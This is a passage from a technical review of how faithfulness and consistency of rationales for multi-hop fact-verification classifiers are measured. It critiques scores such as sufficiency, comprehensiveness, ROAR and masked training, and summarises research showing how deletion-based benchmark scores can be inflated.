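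Si and colleagues wanted explanations at both the sentence and word levels because whole sentences contain irrelevant words, and explainers that mark only words tend to take them from both annotated evidence and noise evidence.

### The definition

According to the 2023 definition, the selected sentences Xₛ and the marked words r are consistent with a prediction Y if and only if they meet two conditions:

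Σ |xᵢ ∩ rᵢ| ≤ ε, summed over the sentences in Xₛ

Σ |xᵢ ∩ rᵢ| → 0, summed over the sentences in X \ Xₛ

X is the full set of evidence sentences, so X \ Xₛ contains the unselected ones. rᵢ is the set of words that the explainer marks in sentence i, and |rᵢ| is the number of those words. The budget ε is the maximum total number of marked words allowed in the selected sentences.

Suppose the budget for the Panax claim is 20 words. An explainer that marks 8 words in E1, 2 in E3 and 6 in E4 uses 16 of them, which meets the first condition. If it marks nothing in E2 and E5, the second sum is 0. Marking "Gulf of Carpentaria" in E5 would raise that sum to 3.

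It's unclear whether 3 is too many, because Si and colleagues give no cut-off and no value for ε. The arrow normally describes a quantity that approaches a limit, but a finished rationale has a fixed number of marked words. Elsewhere, Si and colleagues write that almost all marked words should come from selected sentences, so the arrow presumably means "as few as possible".

The first condition only limits length and doesn't require the explainer to mark anything, so an empty rationale satisfies the whole definition. So does a rationale that selects E1, E3 and E4 but marks words only in E3, which leaves out the hop from the wetlands to the palm. An explainer can also satisfy the second condition by selecting all five sentences, which separates nothing but leaves no unselected sentences to contain stray words.

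The prediction Y appears in the wording of the definition but in neither formula.

### The score

To measure consistency, Si and colleagues calculate what share of each sentence's words the explainer marked. TRO-R is the average share across the selected sentences, and TRO-N is the average share across the unselected ones. (TRO stands for "token rationale overlap".) The score compares the two:

consistency = 1 − TRO-N / TRO-R

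Suppose an explainer marks shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in three selected sentences, and 0.05 in each of two unselected ones. TRO-R is 0.4 and TRO-N is 0.05, so the score is 1 − 0.05/0.4 = 0.875. Here is the same calculation for some other rationales:

| Shares in the selected sentences | Shares in the unselected sentences | TRO-R | TRO-N | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.875 |
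| 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 | 0.025, 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.875 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 0.05, 0, 0 (one word out of 20) | 0, 0 | 0.017 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Halving every share leaves the score unchanged, because only the ratio matters. Equal shares give 0, which is also roughly what an explainer would get by marking words at random. The maximum is 1, and an explainer can reach it by marking a single word in a selected sentence. The score has no minimum. The empty rationale satisfies the definition but has no score, because the formula would divide by zero. A rationale that selects every sentence also has no score, because TRO-N is then an average over nothing.

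The definition counts marked words, but the score averages the share of words marked in each sentence, so sentence length can change the score greatly. For example, if a selected sentence has 10 words, an unselected sentence has 50, and 5 words are marked in each, the shares are 0.5 and 0.1. The score is then 0.8, although half of the marked words are in the unselected sentence. If the selected sentence has 50 words and the unselected one has 10, still with 5 marked in each, the score is −4.

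The share of marked words that are stray, meaning in unselected sentences, also depends on how many sentences of each kind there are. If every sentence has 20 words and the average shares are 0.4 for selected sentences and 0.05 for unselected ones, as in the first example, then three selected and two unselected sentences, roughly the proportions in HoVer, contain 26 marked words, of which 2 (8%) are stray. Five selected and fifteen unselected sentences, roughly the proportions in FEVEROUS, contain 55 marked words, of which 15 (27%) are stray. The score is 0.875 in both cases.

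A simpler measure would be the percentage of marked words that lie in selected sentences, which would show how much of the rationale lies outside them. However, its chance level varies. An explainer that marked words at random would get 60% in the HoVer-like case and 25% in the FEVEROUS-like one, but about 0 in both on Si and colleagues' measure. Reporting both measures would be better than choosing one.

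The score for a dataset also depends on whether the scores or the shares are averaged. Suppose the shares are 0.8 and 0 for one claim, and 0.1 and 0.1 for another. The claims score 1 and 0, which average to 0.5. Averaging the shares first gives 0.45 and 0.05, and a score of 0.89. The published scores match the second method, which gives more weight to claims with long rationales. This method also avoids the undefined scores that empty rationales produce, so a few empty rationales could go unnoticed.

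Si and colleagues warn in a footnote that the score should be read together with the accuracy of the verdicts, to avoid "spurious high consistency". For example, in their results on HoVer, LIME scores 0.71 but its verdict accuracy is exactly 50%, the rate for guessing.

### Two masks and no classifier

The score depends on which sentences the explainer selected, which words it marked and how long the sentences are, not on the classifier's output. If someone kept the two masks and replaced the classifier with one that always answers "supports", the score would stay the same.

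This puts it outside the framework of Shanklin and colleagues, which covers only measures based on a model's outputs. Si and colleagues treat consistency as a separate criterion, so this isn't an error on their part. But it means a good consistency score can't make up for a missing or weak test of faithfulness.

Their system separates the two criteria further because G′, the rationale used in the fidelity test, contains only words that pass both masks. If the word mask keeps "Gulf of Carpentaria" in E5 but the sentence mask drops E5, the classifier never receives those three words in that test. Two explainers that differ only in words like these, which only the word mask keeps, have the same G′ and the same fidelity but different consistency scores.

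Deleting the stray words from the word mask would therefore raise the score to 1 without changing G′ or the fidelity score, provided that some words remain in the selected sentences. So the score measures how well the two masks agree before the system combines them.

In the LIAR-PLUS example with the boilerplate line, from the 2024 paper by Si and colleagues, the claim is that a politician was the only statewide elected official to speak in favour of a guest worker plan at a 2012 party convention in Texas. The explainer selects two sentences, including the boilerplate line. The word mask keeps most of that line, which raises TRO-R and thus the score. It also keeps the word "only" in an unselected sentence, which lowers the score even though the claim depends on that word.

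Agreement between explanations is weak evidence of faithfulness. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) examined the practice of judging an explanation method by how well it agrees with established ones. It compared how five methods, including LIME, ranked the words of the same inputs by importance, and found an average rank correlation of only 0.27, where 1 means identical rankings. The paper argues that many different rankings may be equally faithful, and that without a known correct ranking, agreement shows only that two rankings are similar. Agreement between Si and colleagues' two masks is even weaker evidence, because part of the training objective pushes the two explainers to agree.

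### Having one property without the other

Suppose one classifier takes the direct route to its verdict on the Panax claim and needs E1 and E4, while another takes the longer route through the islands and needs E2, E4 and E5. Neither uses E3. With the same probabilities as in the earlier examples, sufficiency is 0.02 when the rationale includes what the classifier needs and 0.45 when it doesn't. In each sentence where the explainer marks words, it marks 30% of them, including the ones the classifier needs.

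| Route | Sentences selected | Sentences with marked words | Sufficiency (small is good) | Consistency (large is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | E1, E4 | E1, E4 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Direct | E1, E4 | all five | 0.02 | 0 |
| Detour | E1, E4 | E1, E4 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Detour | E1, E4 | E2, E4, E5 | 0.45 | −0.33 |
| Detour | E1, E4 | E4 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Detour | E2, E4, E5 | E2, E4, E5 | 0.02 | 1 |

Marking words in all five sentences for the direct classifier gives a faithful but inconsistent rationale. The combined rationale contains only words from E1 and E4, the sentences the verdict depends on. The marked words in E2, E3 and E5 lower the consistency score to 0, but the sentence mask removes them before they can affect the verdict.

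If an explanation of the detour classifier selects sentences E1 and E4 and marks words only in them, the rationale is consistent because its sentence and word masks match, but unfaithful because it selects the wrong sentences. A sufficiency test reveals the mistake in this case, but it wouldn't if the classifier could use either route.

In the most worrying case, which has a score of −0.33, the word mask correctly identifies the sentences that the classifier used, but the sentence mask doesn't. Either mask can be changed to match the other. Erasing the word marks in E2 and E5 leaves only words from E4, and the rationale is still unfaithful. Changing the sentence selection to E2, E4 and E5 makes the rationale faithful. Both changes raise the consistency score to 1, so the score can't be used to decide which mask to correct.

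### Is consistency worth requiring?

Separating selected from unselected evidence is reasonable because it makes the explanation easier to read. Highlighted words inside a sentence that the explainer did not select will confuse readers, whatever the classifier did.

A low score can also reveal an error. If the sentence mask is meant to show that the verdict didn't depend on E5, and the word mask is meant to show that it depended on three words in E5, one of them must be wrong. Inconsistency is therefore evidence against an explanation, even though consistency is little evidence for it. But this argument only works if both masks describe what the verdict depended on. They could instead describe what is enough for the verdict, the other reading that Shanklin and colleagues distinguish. If a classifier can use either route, then either E1 and E4 or suitable words from E2, E4 and E5 are enough,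 and the masks would disagree even though both were right.

Some experimental evidence also favours keeping irrelevant text out of rationales. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) inserted distracting sentences into the input without changing the correct label. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", for example, they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to the evidence. They measured the share of the inserted text that ended up in the rationale, which they call the attack capture rate and which should ideally be 0.

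Under the strongest attack, select-then-predict models in many cases lost less than 10% of their performance, while models that read the whole input lost 11% to 27%. The select-then-predict models did better when they left the inserted text out of the rationale. Training them on human-marked rationales didn't reliably help, and models trained this way lost 4 to 10 more points of accuracy under attack than models trained without such rationales.

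The attack capture rate resembles TRO-N but is easier to interpret, because Chen and colleagues added the irrelevant sentence themselves, so they knew it had no bearing on the correct label, and they measured performance alongside the capture rate. In their models, any inserted word that enters the rationale also reaches the part that makes the prediction, where it can do harm. In Si and colleagues' design, the sentence mask blocks stray words whether the consistency score is high or low. Chen and colleagues' results are therefore a good argument for filtering out noise, but not for requiring the word mask to agree with the sentence mask.

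The main objection to consistency is that it can penalise an accurate explanation of a bad classifier. Si and colleagues (2024) argue that a reasonable classifier should disregard noise evidence, and they call the words that VMASK marks in E2 and E5 a case of "Right Prediction for Wrong Reasons". But if the classifier did reach its verdict for the wrong reasons, an explanation should show them. If it didn't, VMASK's explanation is wrong and the classifier's reasons may have been fine. A consistency score can't distinguish these two cases, and an explainer that avoids noise evidence will hide the classifier's wrong reasons in the first case.

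So consistency seems a sensible requirement for how an explanation is presented, and a low score is a good reason to check both masks. But for judging whether an explanation is true of the classifier, consistency adds very little to a test of faithfulness.

### The change to "noiselessness"

In the 2024 version of the paper, Si and colleagues renamed the criterion "noiselessness" but kept the formulas for its definition and score. The main definition no longer mentions the prediction, so its wording fits the formulas better, although a restatement in the appendix still mentions it. The word "consistency" remains as the name of the training term that pushes the two explainers to agree.

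The new name overstates what the score measures. If an explainer selects E2 and E5, the two noise sentences, and marks words only in them, its noiselessness is 1 even though the entire rationale comes from noise. The name fits better when annotated evidence replaces the explainer's own sentence selection, which is how Si and colleagues score methods that only mark words. But that version compares the rationale with human annotation, so it is closer to a measure of plausibility.

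The 2024 paper also uses "noiselessness" for a human rating that doesn't use the formula. In both versions, three annotators rated rationales for 50 claims on a scale from 1 to 5. One criterion was whether the marked words were free of irrelevant ones, which the 2023 version called non-redundancy and the 2024 version noiselessness. DiffMask, a post hoc explainer that removes nearly all the words, did particularly well on this criterion.

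### Similar explanations for similar inputs

Elsewhere in the field, consistency usually means something different. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a survey of 361 papers on explanation methods, uses "consistency" for the requirement that identical inputs get identical explanations, and "continuity" for the requirement that similar inputs get similar ones.

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) proposes a test close to the second idea, called dataset consistency. For pairs of inputs, the test measures the correlation between how similar the classifier's internal activations are and how similar the explanations are. An explanation method does well if inputs that produce similar activations also get similar explanations. A companion test, rationale consistency, compares different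 models on the same input. Both tests use the classifier's internal activations, unlike Si and colleagues' score.

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, turned the idea into a training objective called data consistency. Their model, built on BERT, predicts a label and scores each sentence for whether it belongs in the explanation. During training, they hide K random words in the input, run the model again and penalise the change in the sentence scores:

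data consistency loss = |p − pₘ|

Here p holds the sentence scores for the original input and pₘ those for the input with hidden words. K is 10 for MultiRC and FEVER. The rest of the training objective rewards correct labels and agreement with human-marked sentences.

On MultiRC, where each question requires several sentences, adding this term had the following effects (averages over three training runs):

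| | Without data consistency | With data consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human-marked sentences (F1) | 78.3 | 79.4 |
| Label prediction (F1) | 71.0 | 71.7 |
| Label correct and whole explanation found | 16.2% | 19.3% |
| Change in sentence scores after hiding words | 7.83 | 3.01 |

The third row has the most convincing improvement. The gain in label prediction is about as large as the variation between runs, and the smaller change in sentence scores is expected because the model was trained directly to produce it. The paper's text reports gains in explanation quality of up to 2.5 F1 points, but the largest gain in its table is 1.1 points, on MultiRC.

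In one example, the question is which colours Lucy definitely used in a picture, and the proposed answer is "yellow and purple". The original model selected three sentences, including one saying only that she draws her family. With data consistency, it selected just the two that mention a purple dress and yellow feathers. Si and colleagues want this kind of separation, although the training term never refers to noise evidence.

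The method depends heavily on human annotation. Without human-marked sentences, data consistency raised the explanation F1 on MultiRC only from 34.8 to 38.1, a difference well within the variation between runs. On FEVER, data consistency lowered the F1 from 56.1 to 46.9.

Data consistency can also conflict with faithfulness on multi-hop inputs. If training hides "Carpentaria" in E1, the direct route in the Panax example no longer works, and a classifier that can use either route may switch to the islands. A faithful explanation should then change a lot. Atanasova and colleagues anticipated that hiding an important word could change the output completely, so they penalise the absolute difference instead of its square, which would penalise large changes more heavily.

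Data consistency compares one explainer's outputs on two inputs, while Si and colleagues' consistency compares two selections on one input. An explainer could score perfectly on both without using the classifier at all, for example by always selecting the first sentence and marking its first three words.

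## How far can tests that delete text be trusted?

Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and fidelity are informative about predictions on full text only if the classifier handles shortened text in much the same way. But most classifiers are never trained on shortened text. If the verdict on the Panax claim changes when E1 is deleted, the classifier may have relied on E1, or it may just respond erratically to unusual input.

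### Text unlike anything in training

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* how large this effect can be in an image classifier. Its accuracy fell from 76.68% on ordinary photographs to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a uniform colour. But new classifiers trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still there, and most of the original drop came from the classifier's unfamiliarity with damaged images.

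Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, share the worry but consider this argument incomplete. For a single trained classifier, they write, replacing part of the input is without doubt what caused the drop. How the classifier would have responded after different training is a question about a different classifier.

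Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier has learned from data to treat as evidence, but on unfamiliar text the output depends heavily on other things, such as the random starting weights and the training settings. Suppose someone trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then tests a word's importance by replacing it with a mask symbol. Every such test compares the classifier's output for the word with its output for the mask symbol alone, about which it has learned nothing. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed could therefore give the same word different importance.

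How strange the text becomes depends partly on how the tester removes words. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in five ways and recorded how far accuracy fell. It fell least when they replaced each word with a mask symbol or blocked the classifier's attention to it. Replacing the words' internal representations with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy on the film reviews by up to 10.45 points more than the mask symbol did, although the same words were missing. Cutting words out of the text lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did.

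Sufficiency scores may depend less on whether words are cut out or masked. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* compared the two methods in four language models and found similar scores. However, on the same human-marked rationales, sufficiency was positive overall for BERT and negative overall for ModernBERT, a newer model. The paper suggests that the models may respond differently to missing connecting words. If so, sufficiency scores partly reflect how well a classifier handles fragmented text.

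Hase and colleagues propose training the classifier on shortened texts as well as full ones. Their method, counterfactual training, adds to each training batch a copy of every input that keeps the label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. On texts with missing words, it improved BERT's robustness by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between removal methods.

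It also changed the deletion scores. The table gives averages over several rationale lengths, for classifiers with ordinary and with counterfactual training. Hase and colleagues always left the claim or question intact. Local search starts from random selections of words and changes them as long as the score improves.

| Dataset | Explanation method | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, counterfactual | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual |
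|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | LIME | −0.002 | 0.004 | 0.339 | 0.221 |
| FEVER | Local search | −0.020 | −0.037 | 0.377 | 0.241 |
| MultiRC | LIME | −0.052 | −0.059 | 0.398 | 0.286 |
| MultiRC | Local search | −0.102 | −0.098 | 0.400 | 0.270 |

Comprehensiveness fell by about a third, while sufficiency barely changed except on SNLI, where it also got much worse. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar input makes good scores easier to reach, because it is easier to find a selection of words that pushes the classifier's confidence to an extreme.

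That is plausible, but it isn't the only explanation. A classifier trained to answer from a twentieth of the words may have learned to use backup evidence outside the rationale. Removing the rationale would then do less harm because the classifier depends on it less. The experiment compares two differently trained classifiers, so it can't separate these explanations.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, doubt all such comparisons of scores between classifiers, and list this one among eleven that may mislead. The best and worst scores that any explanation can reach differ between classifiers. On one dataset, the upper limit averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be excellent for the first and poor for the second.

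Their toy example bears directly on multi-hop classification. One model outputs 0.7 if features 1 and 2 are both present, plus 0.3 if features 3 and 4 are both present. The other needs only one feature from each pair. Edin and colleagues removed features one at a time, averaged the drops, and searched every possible order for the best scores:

| | Best possible sufficiency (small is good) | Best possible comprehensiveness (large is good) |
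|---|---|---|
| Needs both features of a pair | 0.65 | 0.925 |
| Needs either feature of a pair | 0.325 | 0.6 |

A classifier that combines its evidence therefore scores worse on sufficiency and better on comprehensiveness, even with the best possible explanation. Edin and colleagues rescale each score so that the lowest value any deletion order can produce becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The ideal is then 0 for sufficiency and 1 for comprehensiveness. This makes scores comparable between classifiers, but each classifier must still respond to unfamiliar text.

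### Removing text and retraining

Hooker and colleagues answer the objection about unfamiliar input with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". An explainer ranks the parts of every input in the training and test sets. The tester removes the top-ranked parts of each input, say 10%, trains a new classifier from scratch on the altered training set, and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the explainer has found something informative. Several popular explanation methods for images did no better than random choice on this test.

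Retraining changes what the test measures, though. An ordinary deletion test measures how one classifier behaves without the rationale, while ROAR measures whether a new classifier can learn to predict the label without it. Suppose the original classifier relies on E1 for the Panax claim and the explainer correctly marks E1. If the tester deletes the equivalent of E1 for every claim, a new classifier could learn to reach the label through the islands in E2 and E5 instead. Accuracy would stay high, so the correct explanation would score poorly.

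Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one being explained, and that redundant information can hide an effect. ROAR also gives one result for a whole dataset, so readers can't use it to check whether the rationale for a particular claim is faithful. The retrained classifier can also predict the label from the pattern of gaps left by the deleted text.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text and addressed the problem of redundant words. Their example is the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." An explainer may correctly mark "great", but a classifier retrained without that word can use "liked". Their version therefore removes a tenth of the words, retrains the classifier, ranks the words again using the new classifier, and repeats. In the second round, a good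 explainer should mark "liked". They tested four explanation methods on eight datasets and found none that was consistently better than the others. How well each method did relative to the others depended on the task and the type of classifier, so a result from film reviews may not hold for fact verification.

In the Panax case, repeated rounds would eventually remove the detour too. The final score would then apply to a series of classifiers, and only the first is the one we wanted to understand.

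A good ROAR result can also be misleading. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the importance maps that explainers produce for images. Blurring a map uses no information from the classifier, so it can't add any about how the classifier works. It still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. This seems to be because a blurred map removes connected areas instead of scattered pixels. On a dataset of bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels left the retrained classifier at 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same size left it at 28%.

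Words in a sentence help predict each other, somewhat as neighbouring pixels do. ROAR might therefore give higher scores to explainers that mark whole sentences than to those that mark scattered words, regardless of which words the classifier used. This is a guess, since Song and colleagues tested only images, but if it is right, it would affect comparisons between sentence-level and word-level explanations.

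### Higher scores for the same explanations

Unfamiliar input can distort scores by accident, but someone can also exploit it to inflate them. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, named for the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. They built a wrapper that raises a classifier's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores without improving its explanations.

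The wrapper relies on the fact that shortened texts are easy to recognise. It contains a second classifier, the detector, which Hsia and colleagues trained on full texts, rationales alone, and texts with the rationale missing. For the shortened texts, the detector also has to guess which label the original classifier gave to the full text. The wrapper then does one of three things:

- For a full text, it passes the text to the original classifier and returns the usual prediction.
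- For a rationale alone, it returns the guessed label with a probability of 1, which makes sufficiency as good as possible.
- For a text without its rationale, it gives the guessed label a probability of 0, which makes comprehensiveness as good as possible.

On ordinary inputs, the wrapper returns the same predictions and the explainer marks the same words. But on a dataset of film reviews, comprehensiveness rose by 0.59 on average and sufficiency improved by 0.05. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the gains were 0.63 and 0.20. Sufficiency had less room to improve on the film reviews because the classifier was already 86% confident on average when it received only the rationale.

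The effect was just as large on the two datasets closest to multi-hop fact verification. In the table, lower sufficiency scores are better, which is the reverse of the paper's convention.

| Dataset | Rationale | Comprehensiveness before | after | Sufficiency before | after | Macro-F1 before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | LIME | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 71.4 | 71.0 |
| MultiRC | Random words | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
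| FEVER | LIME | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 90.7 | 90.0 |
| FEVER | Random words | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 90.7 | 90.0 |

With the wrapper, random words got a far better comprehensiveness score than LIME got without it. Predictions did change slightly on these datasets, presumably because the detector mistook some full texts for shortened ones. (The paper also tested attention weights and gradients on FEVER, but those scores repeat the ones for another dataset exactly, which looks like a copying error.)

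Nobody suggests that ordinary classifiers contain such a detector. The result matters because researchers compare classifiers by these scores and sometimes train classifiers to improve them. Such training could reward special behaviour on shortened text without changing how the classifier handles full text. This trick requires changing the classifier, so it can't affect a comparison of two post hoc explainers on one unchanged classifier.

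An explainer can still benefit from a classifier's odd responses to shortened text. Hase and colleagues gave each explanation method about 1,000 runs of the classifier per input. One method tried random selections of words and kept the best-scoring selection. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. LIME may be a weak method, or many selections of words may produce high confidence for reasons unrelated to the original prediction.

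### Making masked text familiar

ROAR trains a new classifier for every explainer and tests that one instead of the original. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid both problems by training one classifier to handle any pattern of missing words and using that same classifier for predictions. Half the texts in each training batch are complete. For each of the others, the procedure picks a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the words at random.

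They checked the result in three ways. First, the special training did not reduce accuracy on complete texts, on average, over 16 datasets. Second, when every word was masked, the specially trained classifiers were about as accurate as always guessing the most common label, which is the best anyone could expect without any text. Ordinary classifiers did worse. Third, because an explainer doesn't choose words at random, they used a statistical test to compare the classifier's internal activations on text masked according to an explanation with those on randomly masked text. Only the specially trained classifiers passed consistently, although passing can't prove that the text is familiar to the classifier.

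Madsen and colleagues then masked words in order of importance, a tenth at a time, and measured how much faster performance fell than under random masking. They conclude that methods which themselves mask words are the most faithful, but their figures are less clear. On film reviews, masking one word at a time scored 51.6 and a simple gradient method scored 12.2, where random masking scores 0. But only the masking method distinguished words that favour a label from words that count against it. Without that advantage, it scored 16.6 on the reviews. On bAbI-2, a synthetic reading task that requires two supporting facts, it scored 28.5 without the advantage, the same as the gradient method.

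This is the most convincing fix for unfamiliar input, because the classifier under test is also the one in use. It can't help anyone who must explain an existing classifier, since further training would change it. It doesn't stop manipulation either, because a detector can still recognise mask symbols. Madsen and colleagues also report unstable training on bAbI-2 and a similar task with three supporting facts, where up to three of five runs of the larger RoBERTa model failed to converge. They attribute this to training settings that hadn't been tuned for synthetic tasks, but these two tasks are the ones in their collection that most resemble multi-hop classification.

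*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) combines masked training with smaller deletions. It trains a copy of the classifier on texts with up to a fixed share of the words missing and never removes more than that share in the test. If the limit is 10% of a 200-word text and the rationale has 60 words, the test removes 20 of the 60 at random and averages the results over several draws. The test texts therefore stay similar to the training texts. But the test again evaluates a modified copy, and if the classifier can reach its prediction in two ways, a partial deletion will often leave one of them intact.

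### Masking by degrees

Deleting words also treats every word in the rationale as equally important. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, respond to this and to the strangeness of gaps by deleting only some of the numbers that a language model uses to represent each word. For sufficiency, their test keeps a random share of those numbers equal to the word's importance score, so a word with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80% of them. For comprehensiveness, it would keep about 20%. The text never loses a moderately important word completely, and the tester doesn't have to decide where the rationale ends.

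To evaluate the change, Zhao and Aletras counted how often each measure scored a real explanation method above random importance scores. The share rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. These are clear improvements, but the results are still poor, since a coin toss would score 0.5. Ties may explain some of the low figures, because the formulas set every negative drop to zero and a tie counts as a failure. On MultiRC, the dataset whose questions require several sentences to answer, partial masking raised the share for sufficiency from 0.282 to 0.527 but slightly lowered it for comprehensiveness, from 0.434 to 0.406.

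Partly erased words are no more natural than missing ones, although they may disturb the classifier less. The method also needs graded importance scores. Si and colleagues' masks contain only ones and zeros, so the test keeps the selected words whole and turns all others into zeros. This is ordinary deletion, using one of the methods that did badly in Hase and colleagues' comparison. Some papers, such as *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025), report both versions of the test, which at least shows when a conclusion depends on the choice.

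Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, use partial masking to find a rationale instead of testing one. Each word gets a mask value λ between 0 and 1, which blends its representation x with an uninformative one, b:

masked input = λ · x + (1 − λ) · b

complement = (1 − λ) · x + λ · b

One method adjusts a mask step by step so that the text it keeps favours the label as strongly as possible, the text it removes favours the label as weakly as possible, and little text is kept. The search therefore optimises for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

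An unrestricted search of this kind tends to find bizarre inputs that a classifier labels with great confidence. To guard against this, Brinner and Zarrieß take b from padding, the filler that brings texts to equal length and that classifiers learn to ignore. They also add random noise during the search, and they make each word's mask value influence those of its neighbours so that the rationale consists of connected passages.

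These safeguards reduce the risk but don't remove it, since padding normally comes at the end of a text, not in the middle. A good score on either measure is also weak evidence for a rationale found by optimising that measure. Multi-hop evidence adds another difficulty because the method defines neighbours by position, so the last word of E1 counts as a neighbour of the first word of E2. The mask could therefore spread from a useful sentence into a useless one just because they are next to each other.

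### Testing the tests

Faithfulness measures are difficult to compare because nobody knows the right explanation of a real prediction. Shanklin and colleagues proved that measures can rank explanations in opposite orders, but their proof doesn't show which measure is better. To find out, researchers need cases where they know at least part of the right explanation.

The test that Zhao and Aletras used assumes that a real explanation method is more faithful than random scores. Hooker and colleagues found that several popular methods were no better than random, which makes this assumption doubtful, at least for images. A measure that doesn't rate such a method above random scores may therefore be correct.

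Zheng and colleagues take a single explainer's output and add more random errors to it at each step. If the original explanation is reasonably faithful, each step should make it worse, so they know the correct ranking. Ordinary deletion tests sometimes ranked random explanations above ones that matched the known answer. Their test recovered the correct ranking better than deletion tests did on images, time series and text.

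*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) proposes editing the model itself, which is a more direct approach. If researchers change the facts that a model draws on, they know which of two explanations is faithful and can count how often a measure scores it higher. For multi-hop classifiers, they could build one classifier that must use E1 and another that must use the islands, then check whether a measure scores the correct rationale higher for each. This seems more informative than another comparison with random scores, although a measure that works on edited models might still fail on ordinary ones.

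### Missing sentences and missing words

Most of this evidence comes from deleting words in short texts such as film reviews. In multi-hop classification, testers also delete whole sentences. The shortened text can still be unlike the training data, even though the remaining sentences are fluent. In Si and colleagues' version of HoVer, for example, every claim comes with five pieces of evidence, so a classifier trained on it sees no training examples with only two.

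Removing a sentence can also break a reference in another. Suppose E2 read "It runs along the coast opposite the islands". With E1 in place, "it" clearly means the wetlands, but without E1 it refers to nothing. The test would then show that the classifier needed E1, but not whether it needed the fact in E1 or just the name. Sentences in PolitiHop seem especially prone to this problem, because those for each claim come from a single article and were written to be read in order. A tester could replace "it" with "the wetlands" before deleting E1. If the verdict then stays the same, the classifier needed only the name.

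HoVer's labels cause another problem, because "not supported" covers both refuted claims and claims without enough evidence. If a claim is true and someone deletes the evidence for it, a good classifier should switch from "supports" to "not supported", and comprehensiveness will be high. If the claim is false and someone deletes the sentence that refutes it, "not supported" is still the right answer, now for lack of evidence. Comprehensiveness will be low even if the classifier relied entirely on the deleted sentence. Averaging over both kinds of claim would hide this difference.

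Deleting words from the evidence leaves the claim intact but reduces the evidence to fragments. A sufficiency test that keeps only the human-marked words in HoVer removes about four-fifths of the text. E4 might shrink to "Carpentaria palm genus", which no longer states how the three words are related. A comprehensiveness test on the same rationale removes only a fifth of the text, so it leaves longer stretches of ordinary prose. If fragments make the classifier less confident, sufficiency will look worse than it should, and readers may wrongly conclude that the rationale is missing a hop.

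Masked training needs some changes before it can help here. Random masking almost never removes exactly one sentence. If half the words are masked, the chance that a particular 20-word sentence disappears entirely is about one in a million, so training would have to mask whole sentences as well. The usual practice of keeping the original label is also wrong for HoVer. If E1 and the detour through the islands were removed from a copy of the Panax example, the copy would still be labelled "supports", although under the dataset's rule the remaining evidence no longer supports the claim. Training on many such copies could encourage the classifier to guess from the wording of the claim.

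One advantage of sentence-level tests over word-level tests is that there are few enough combinations to try them all. Five evidence sentences can be kept or dropped in 32 ways, and the ten in LIAR-PLUS in 1,024. Only FEVEROUS, with 20 pieces of evidence and about a million combinations, would take a lot of computation. For a HoVer claim, a tester could run the classifier on all 32 versions and list every set of sentences that leads to the verdict. In the Panax case, the list would show whether the classifier can use E1, the islands or either, which a single sufficiency or comprehensiveness score can't show.

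## Is an explanation faithful if the classifier sees nothing but the selected text?

Deletion tests give a classifier shortened text that may be unlike anything in its training. Select-then-predict models avoid this problem because the predictor, which outputs the label, receives only selected text both in training and in use. Text that never reaches the predictor can't influence it, so many researchers call these models faithful by design. But the explainer, which selects the text, receives all of it, so the model as a whole is not faithful by design.

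### Training the explainer and the predictor together

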